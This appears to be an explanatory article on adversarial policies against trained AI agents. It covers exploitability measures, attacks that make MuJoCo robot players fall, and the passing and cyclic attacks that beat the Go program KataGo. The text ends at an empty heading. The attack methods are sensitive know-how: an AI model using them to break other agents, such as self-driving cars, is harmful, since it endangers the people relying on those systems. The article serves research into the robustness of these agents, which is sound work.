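# Exploitability of cooperative agents by adversarial policies

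## What does it mean to exploit an agent?

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that someone has trained or chosen to make one particular agent, the victim, do badly. It uses only moves open to any ordinary participant, such as placing stones on a board, steering a car through traffic or sending offers in a negotiation, and does not tamper with the victim's software or sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced such attacks against simulated robots that kick, block and wrestle, and researchers have since used them to beat Go programs that play better than any human.

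In contests such as wrestling and Go, one side can only win what the other loses. In much of the work people want from AI agents, such as buying supplies, driving on shared roads or working in a team, an agent does well partly by helping those who help it. That readiness to help gives an attacker something else to exploit. To assess how much it adds to an agent's exploitability, we first need the terms researchers developed for contests, and then an account of where those terms stop applying.

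### Policies, rewards and frozen opponents

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn on the heat when the room gets too cold. The policy of a modern game-playing program is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, which takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to set those weights. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely.

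An agent learning to play a game needs an opponent. Developers commonly use self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so that its opponents get stronger at the same pace as it does.

Researchers usually describe the setting as a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states (every position the game can be in), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a reward function for each player. The two reward functions can be opposites, be identical, or agree in some states and conflict in others.

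Gleave and colleagues also assume that the victim's policy is fixed. They defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Their attacker can play against the victim any number of times and observe its actions, but cannot read its weights.

Freezing the victim makes the attacker's task far easier. An opponent that keeps learning is a moving target, and a trick that works today may fail tomorrow. A frozen victim answers any given situation with the same probabilities every time, so the attacker can treat those probabilities as part of the rules. Suppose T(s, a, b) gives the chances of each next state when the attacker plays a and the victim plays b in state s, and suppose the victim plays b there with probability π(b | s). The attacker then faces the rule

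T′(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s, a, b), summed over the victim's actions b,

in which the second player no longer appears. What remains is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem for which people designed reinforcement learning in the first place. The attacker need not even know the victim's probabilities, because it can learn by trial and error what its own actions lead to.

### Measuring a weakness in a zero-sum game

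Rock-paper-scissors shows the whole procedure in miniature. The winner of a round gains one point, the loser drops one, and a tie pays nothing. This makes it a zero-sum game: one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Take a victim that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. For an attacker, this victim is a machine with three levers:

- Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round.
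- Rock beats scissors as often as it loses to paper, for an average of 0.
- Scissors beats paper a quarter of the time and loses to rock half the time, for an average of −0.25.

The best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that earns the most against it, which here means playing paper every round. A best response is tailored to one opponent, and *StratFormer* (2026) points out that it can itself be highly exploitable if the attacker has misjudged that opponent. For example, an attacker that always plays paper loses every round to anyone who switches to scissors.

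A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. This policy also guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent. Zero is therefore the player's security value, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. This payoff is called the value of the game.

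Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as the expected payoff that a best response achieves above the value of the game. For a victim's policy π,

exploitability(π) = max u(α, π) − v,

where u(α, π) is the attacker's average payoff, the maximum runs over every policy α the attacker could adopt, and v is the value of the game to the attacker. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 points a round. A player that always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and one that mixes evenly has an exploitability of 0.

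In many games the first player has an advantage, and v can be as hard to find as perfect play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard solution, which is to have a best response play half its games from each seat and average the results. Because one seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage, v cancels out. An agent with zero exploitability on this measure cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided it plays both seats equally often.

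The formula requires a maximum over all possible attackers, which nobody can compute in a large game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations for five games with millions of distinguishable situations. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the calculation barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and Go has about 10^170 positions. For games of that size, researchers train an attacker and report how much it wins. This figure is a lower bound on how much the victim can lose, because a better attacker might win more.

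The bound's looseness can be measured when the true exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained attacker on deliberately bad poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, the true figure was 2.33 big blinds per game (the big blind is the standard forced bet, and the figure adds up both seats). The trained attacker found 1.61, or 69 per cent, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the trained attacker found 8.71 of a possible 8.80 and the older method only 5.69. So a competent attacker can miss some of the exploitability of even a very weak player, and which attacker does better depends on the victim.

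The practical remedy is to try several attackers and keep the best. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three, each produced by a different method, and still calls the result a lower bound. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained attackers against successive frozen versions of their agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the three-player game, the attackers won about 1 unit a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. A larger attacker network did no better, which is some evidence that 0.25 is near the maximum, although a different kind of attacker could still win more.

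Exploitability also does not measure how hard an agent's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable, even though the first is the better player. Many studies therefore also report how much training an attacker needed before it began to win.

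### When interests partly agree

Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simple example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose. But if both keep their caps, both end up worse off than if they had swapped.

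This is the prisoner's dilemma. It is the best-known social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Its conventional payoffs, with the row player's number first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Defecting is also the safe choice because a defector gets at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0, so the security value is 1 per round.

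Repetition makes more policies possible, and three come up constantly. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the simplest form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with players who cooperate. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, note that tit-for-tat can never score higher than its partner, because it defects only in reply to a defection.

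An attacker's best strategy against tit-for-tat depends on its goal. Suppose they play 200 rounds, the length of each match in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first tournament of such programs. A self-interested attacker, which seeks its own gain, cooperates for 199 rounds and defects in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer reply. It scores 602 points and the victim 597. A purely harmful attacker, which seeks the victim's loss, defects in every round. It scores only 204 and the victim 199, so compared with the self-interested attacker it gives up 398 points to lower the victim's score by 398. In a zero-sum game the two attackers would behave identically, because every point the victim loses is a point the attacker gains.

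Published attacks differ on whether the attacker aims to harm the victim or to increase its own reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) model an attacker that minimises the victim's return. They treat the attack as zero-sum whether the agents' original relationship is cooperative, competitive or mixed. Gleave and colleagues maximise the attacker's own reward, which is equivalent in the zero-sum games they study. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe that even competitive games often break this equivalence, for instance by giving both sides the same reward for a draw or by adding small rewards for good movement. An attacker can then accumulate reward without hurting the victim, so Guo, Wu and colleagues train the attacker on the difference between its reward and the victim's.

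Taking the difference between the players' scores turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. This restores a single number but ignores how many points each player scored. Against tit-for-tat, the largest possible lead is 5 points, and both attackers above achieve it, one at 602 to 597 and the other at 204 to 199. An attacker trained only on the difference would have no reason to prefer either result, although the first is nearly perfect for the victim and the second is disastrous.

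The victim's score also needs a baseline, and there are two candidates. The first is the security value, the score the victim can guarantee itself, which is 200 points over 200 rounds. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat scores 199 and always-cooperate scores 0. The second is a fair share, which most people would put at the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns in this game. A victim can score above the first baseline and well below the second. If an attacker defects on an always-cooperator every other round, the victim averages 1.5 points a round and the attacker averages 4. The victim scores more than its security value of 1 point a round, but few people would hesitate to say that the attacker is exploiting it.

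Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, use the fair-share baseline for language models that play bargaining and dilemma games. They take a fixed pool of hostile strategies, record how much each earns against the model, subtract the fair payoff and average the results. They acknowledge that this gives the advantage of one pool, not the true worst case. The measure also counts only the attacker's earnings. A constant defector scores 2 points a round against an always-cooperator but about −2 against tit-for-tat. The measure therefore registers no exploitation in the second case, even though the tit-for-tat player has lost two thirds of what cooperation would have brought.

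The security value can mislead in the other direction, because an agent may fall below it when nobody is attacking. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that this can happen when each player follows a different Nash equilibrium. A game in *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, shows how. Two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different concerts, both get 0. Either friend can guarantee an average of two thirds by choosing their preferred concert with probability one third. But if each goes to their own favourite, they are following different equilibria and both get 0. A payoff below the security value is therefore a reason to look for an attacker, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

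### Blunders and generosity

A shop can lose money to its customers for two quite different reasons. A cashier might lose count when a customer keeps swapping banknotes during a sale, and by mistake hand over too much change. The same shop might also refund goods without asking for a receipt, and someone might bring in things bought elsewhere. This second loss comes from a policy that the shop chose knowingly and that most of its customers value.

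The useful test is whether fixing the weakness would also harm dealings with honest partners. Teaching a cashier to count properly does not affect honest customers. Requiring receipts for refunds stops the cheat, but it also turns away honest people who have lost theirs. In game-theoretic terms, turning them away is needless defection, which means defecting on a partner who would have cooperated.

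Exploitation has a clear meaning in a two-player zero-sum game. Perfect play guarantees the value of the game, so a victim that gets less on average must have made mistakes, and it can correct them without giving up any guarantee. Wang and colleagues, for example, say their Go victims lost through "serious blunders". Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason, noting that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) expect agents from positive-sum games, where both sides can gain together, to be easier to exploit because they may have learned to cooperate "in an exploitable fashion". However, they tested only zero-sum games.

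Trust, like generosity, can be sensible or mistaken depending on whom an agent meets. An agent that trusts acts on what another tells it without checking, or moves first and relies on the other to follow. A refund desk that meets one cheat in a thousand customers probably does well to ask no questions, but the same policy is a mistake if every second customer is a cheat. Under the dilemma payoffs, if an agent plays 200 rounds with a partner drawn at random from a group of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, tit-for-tat earns it more on average than always-defect when more than one partner in 397 is a tit-for-tat player. This is because tit-for-tat earns one point less than always-defect against a defector, but 396 points more with a tit-for-tat player.

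## How can an opponent that plays badly defeat a trained agent?

In You Shall Not Pass, a game between two simulated humanoid robots, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker wins 47 per cent of episodes against one runner. Gleave and colleagues trained a different blocker against the same runner. This blocker never stands up and does not touch the runner. It lies on the ground with its limbs contorted, yet it wins 86 per cent of episodes because the runner falls over.

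### The games, the victims and the attack

Gleave and colleagues used four games that a team at OpenAI had built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, along with the trained players the team had published. Besides You Shall Not Pass, they used Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out in which the goalkeeper wins if it stays near the goal and keeps the ball from going between the posts. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and one wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

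The eleven victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. They had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps (each player picks one action per time step). Gleave said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that his team preferred OpenAI's players to its own because nobody could then blame the result on the team's poor training of the victims.

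The attacker had no access to the victim's internals. It began with random weights and learned through proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it received no direct reward for standing, blocking or any other sensible behaviour. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train any victim, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, because a beginner facing a skilled opponent had no easier stages to learn from, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying.

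Gleave said that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. Continued learning does not fully protect a victim. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy a self-driving car, periodically reset it to factory settings, and train against it. The resulting policy might then work on other cars until they adapted.

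### Where the attack worked and where it didn't

In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground. Gleave and colleagues report that it wins 93 per cent of shoot-outs, compared with 80 per cent for a normal goalkeeper. The gain is much smaller than in You Shall Not Pass.

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker could not win by lying down. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. The first victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of episodes. The attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of episodes against the other two victims, fewer than normal opponents won. In Sumo Ants, it never won more than 12 per cent.

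These figures describe the best of five attackers trained against each victim from different random starts. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack in You Shall Not Pass from eight random starts, and the win rate averaged only just above 50 per cent. An independent replication, Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reached 71 per cent in the same game and 81 per cent in Kick and Defend. Its attackers won 70, 12 and 36 per cent of games against the three humanoid wrestlers and failed against the ants.

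An attacker can train several policies and use the best one, so 86 per cent is the better guide to how often the runner can lose. The average shows that a single training run doesn't find the weakness very reliably. Even a 50 per cent win rate needs explaining, because a blocker that doesn't move at all wins less than 1 per cent of the time.

### What makes the victim fail

A body on the ground might simply get in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed reading for its opponent's position, typical of the start of a game, and left its network unchanged. A runner in this condition cannot see where the blocker is but can still collide with it. The blocker's share of wins changed as follows:

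| | Ordinary blocker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees its opponent** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner does not see its opponent** | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner almost eliminates the attacker's wins, so the attack must work through what the runner observes rather than through obstruction. The runner's inputs give the correct positions of the attacker's limbs, but the runner responds badly to these observations.

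Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but later evidence is mixed. When Guo and colleagues reran the original attack and blinded the victims, the victims' rate of wins and draws rose from 45 to 97 per cent in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans it rose only from 65 to 68 per cent, which suggests that the attacking wrestler gains little from being seen. The Safe RL Team reproduced the benefit of blinding only in You Shall Not Pass. In the other games, their blinded victims played badly against almost every opponent. The team explains that victims in those games observe positions relative to their own bodies, so a fixed reading describes an opponent that moves along with the victim.

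Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would defeat agents that had only met competent opponents. They used one opponent that moves at random and another that exerts no force on its joints. Both won less than 1 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in the wrestling games, so unfamiliarity alone does not defeat those victims. In Kick and Defend, however, the same two opponents won between 30 and 50 per cent of episodes as goalkeepers. Kickers often fail even when the goalkeeper isn't trying to defend, and the adversarial policy's 93 per cent win rate includes some of those failures.

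The team also examined the activations in the victims' networks, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They recorded 128 activations per time step while a victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were usual. They then used the model to estimate how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least probable against the attacker. Against other normal opponents they were mostly ordinary, although in Sumo Humans they were as unusual as against the random opponent.

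This confirms that the attacker pushes the network into unusual states, but it doesn't explain the falls. The network's activations were only slightly more probable against the random opponent than against the attacker, yet the random opponent hardly ever wins outside Kick and Defend, so the particular states the attacker finds must matter as well. Gleave and colleagues suggest using improbable activations as an alarm that switches the agent to a more cautious policy, but many harmless opponents would presumably set it off too.

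The comparison between humanoids and ants was meant to test whether victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what they observe. A humanoid's joint positions supply 24 numbers to the victim's observation and an ant's supply 15, and more numbers allow more combinations that never came up in training. The attacker's far lower win rate in Sumo Ants fits this hypothesis. But Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants also have four legs and a low centre of mass, while a humanoid must balance constantly. An ant may stay on its feet even when its observations are equally confusing. Filan proposed setting an ant attacker against a humanoid victim to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI had not trained any victims for that match.

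Gleave's best guess is that victims learn cues that work against normal opponents and then overreact to exaggerated versions of them. For example, a kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts where it will dive, and step to one side in response. A goalkeeper in an extreme posture could then trigger a step so large that the kicker loses its balance. None of the experiments tests this guess directly.

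### Why self-play left the weakness in place

These victims had already trained through self-play for hundreds of millions of time steps against opponents that were trying to win. Gleave told Filan that when his team trained the normal opponents further against the frozen victims, the opponents did not improve. Each pair of players had settled into a local equilibrium, in which small changes to the opponent's policy bring no gain. A very different policy raises the blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass by 39 percentage points, so this was not a Nash equilibrium. The attacker started from random weights, which let it reach policies far from anything the victim had faced.

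The results also form a loop. The attacker beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the attacker. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Proofs that self-play converges on good play usually assume there are no such loops. When there are, an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent while getting worse against others.

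### Retraining the victim

The natural defence is to train the victim against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million time steps, and the attacker's win rate fell from about 87 per cent to about 10. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner that faced each opponent in half its episodes did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

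Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. They report that a new attacker won 88 per cent of episodes against it and 76 per cent against the original runner. The new attacker also lies on the ground, but it wins by tripping the runner. The team found this somewhat encouraging, because the new attacker needed physical contact to win and the first had not. But one more round of attack on one runner cannot rule out that some posture would still confuse it, and the runner is still making a basic mistake when it trips over an opponent it can see.

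Whether correcting a victim's blunder harms its play against normal opponents depends on how it is retrained. After Wu and colleagues retrained the runner on episodes against their own attacker, it beat that attacker more than 95 per cent of the time but beat an ordinary blocker only 16 per cent of the time on average. Guo and colleagues retrained the runner on a mixture of normal and hostile episodes, and its win rate against an ordinary blocker was 59 per cent, compared with 60 before. The loss of ordinary skill therefore seems to come mainly from retraining against a narrow range of opponents.

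Training against a weak attacker may give little protection against a strong one. Guo and colleagues retrained an agent that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II against the original kind of attack. It then won or drew 87 per cent of games against that attacker, but 4 per cent against an attacker trained by their own method. Gleave and colleagues had proposed a broader remedy, population-based training, in which the victim faces a growing variety of opponents.

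### How later work extended the attack

Several teams gave the attacker more information. Wu and colleagues had the attacker learn a model of the victim from the victim's observations and actions. They also gave it extra reward for changing the victim's actions, weighted by an estimate of how much attention the victim was paying to the attacker. This raised the attacker's average win rate from about 50 to 60 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, and from 90 to 100 per cent in a simulated game of Pong. The attention estimates helped in You Shall Not Pass, where replacing them with random ones lowered the win rate to about 40 per cent.

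In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman let the attacker observe the victim's internal state at every time step. In a simulated football game, the attacker could see the victim's activations, the victim's estimate of how well it was doing and the probabilities of its next actions. Attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million time steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million. To do this, an outsider would need the victim's weights, which some developers publish. Casper and colleagues think a developer looking for flaws in its own agent is a more realistic user of the method.

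Guo and colleagues changed the attacker's goal to maximizing the difference between its reward and the victim's. Their attacker won 98 per cent of StarCraft II games, compared with 31 per cent for the original method. In Sumo Ants, it exploited a loophole by jumping off the arena, since a match counts as a draw if a player falls before touching its opponent. It avoided defeat in about 88 per cent of matches, mostly through draws. Blinding the victim made no difference, because the attack does not depend on the victim making a mistake.

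*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a neutral third party to carry out the attack in systems with many participants. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adapts the attack to cooperative games, where an attacker can ruin the shared score by not doing its part. In one game, an ordinary adversarial policy reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so the result gave no information about the victims. A version designed to avoid this self-sabotage still found a weakness in a player of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The player scored 240 with the partner it had trained with and 4.6 with the attacker.

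The robots in the original study were far from expert, and Gleave told Filan in 2020 that nobody knew whether the attack would work on a state-of-the-art system. He suspected that it would defeat any agent that relied on a neural network alone. He expected programs such as AlphaGo to be much harder to defeat because they look several moves ahead, so the attacker would have to fool the network even after the search had revealed the consequences of a bad move.

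## Why do superhuman Go engines lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat?

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, looks many moves ahead and plays far better than any human. Gleave expected that looking ahead in this way would make AlphaGo hard to defeat. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo for both its lookahead and its strength, since an attack that worked on it would probably work on many weaker systems. Their best attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to a beginner on their team.

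### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) defines a group as stones of one colour that connect along the lines, and its liberties as the empty points next to it. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board.

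A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, which Go players call eyes. The opponent can't play in either eye, because a stone there would have no liberties. If a group has only one eye, an opponent who has filled all the outside liberties can play in it and capture the group, as *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) illustrates. Players often leave a doomed group on the board uncaptured and call its stones dead.

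A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. Computers need a rule that works without agreement, so Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules. Each player scores a point for every intersection their stones occupy and for every empty intersection in a region that touches only their stones, so an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. Before scoring, the modified rules remove stones that sit inside an opposing group, but only if that group would survive any number of enemy moves in a row. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point prevents draws.

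### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines these with a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy to a human player's intuition and the search to a player imagining what might happen next.

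The search adds one position at a time to a tree of continuations, and each addition is a visit. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply for the opponent, and so on until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for every move on the path. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search picks the move c with the highest value of

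V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions explored so far after move c, and P(c) is the probability the policy gives to c. The number of positions explored after c is n(c), N is the total for all available moves, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has barely explored, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

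KataGo learns through self-play. Its network's policy output is trained to predict which moves the search will choose, and its value output is trained to predict who will win. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues attacked a much later version. They estimate that without search it plays like a top-100 European player, and that above about 128 search visits per move it plays better than any human.

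The search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it relies on the network's evaluation of the positions where it stops. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, searching further helps only if it reaches the consequences.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone with a working copy of a Go program has at least this much access. The researchers adapted KataGo's training method to produce an attacker instead of a good player.

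Like the attackers in the robot games, KataGo's attacker trains against a frozen victim, a method that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker's search also differs from KataGo's. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose good replies, so it discards any trap that a good player would avoid. The attacker's search instead samples a reply from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree. If KataGo tends to blunder in some position, the search will favour moves that lead to that blunder.

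These samples show how KataGo would play without search, so they underestimate its strength when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of these points. It predicts KataGo's moves more accurately, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They used the version without KataGo's search for most of their results.

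The attacker starts with random weights and would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The attacker first plays an early checkpoint, a copy of KataGo's network saved partway through training. Once it wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later checkpoint. After the attacker can beat the latest network without search, KataGo searches with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At these later stages, the attacker must win 75 per cent of its games to move on.

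### The passing attack and the patch

The first attacker trained only against versions of KataGo that did not search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against the latest network.

The attacker wins by claiming one corner of the board and scattering a few weak stones through the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The attacker scores its corner, but the empty space around the scattered stones touches both colours, so it counts for neither player.

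KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average a win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The attacker's own network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge these positions correctly.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues report that some Go players doubted whether this was a real weakness, since two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and give KataGo the win. But KataGo lost under the computer rules it was supposed to be following. It had trained under these rules more often than under any other set, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make it pass like a human, so it probably hadn't just learned to stop playing when a human would.

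Simple programs could also exploit the weakness. One that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against the latest network playing without search. An earlier network without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. Even a little search removes most of the problem. The trained passing attacker could not beat KataGo once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

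Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is certainly its own. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch slightly weakened KataGo in ordinary play. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, and with 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000.

The patch also created a new weakness, because a fixed rule that blocks one kind of mistake can also block moves that a good player needs. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses their stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched program cannot pass, so it has to make the losing move. Wang and colleagues found this when another attacker, whose training started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs. That attacker lost to unpatched KataGo.

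### The cyclic attack

With the patch in place, Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker from random weights. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. It works against the unpatched program too, and against far more search than the passing attack could handle:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
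| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, because each comes from only 50 games. More search clearly helps KataGo but doesn't make it safe. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout, and giving it more did not improve its results.

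Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent as much, won 94 per cent of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Much of the attacker's computing power went to running KataGo's own search during the training games. The attacker needed less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo.

### How KataGo loses a won game

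*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game in which the attacker plays White against patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The analysis is by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team.

White plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent. At move 20, White begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere, White stays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

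From move 74, White uses its "dead" stones to help trap the black stones around them. Those black stones form a closed ring, and White surrounds it from the outside over more than 100 moves.

Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone with only a few months' experience might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 it cannot save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

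In most games that the attacker wins, KataGo's estimate of its own chances stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game where KataGo had 4,096 visits, however, the estimate swung back and forth. It was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, 99 per cent at move 268 and below 1 per cent at move 272. The attacker captured the group on the next move.

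These late reversals suggest that the search detects the danger only when it reaches the capture. To test how much search KataGo needs, Pelrine picked ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits. It chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

However, the attacker can adapt by setting its trap earlier. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo lost its ring an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to save the game. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the fully trained attacker increased this gap to 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

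The attacker makes mistakes. Pelrine examined ten games that it lost, and in four of them it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. It made some of these errors because its search modelled KataGo as playing without looking ahead, and so failed to predict that KataGo would defend. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that would have made sense even if the ring had not been in danger.

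### A circle of winners

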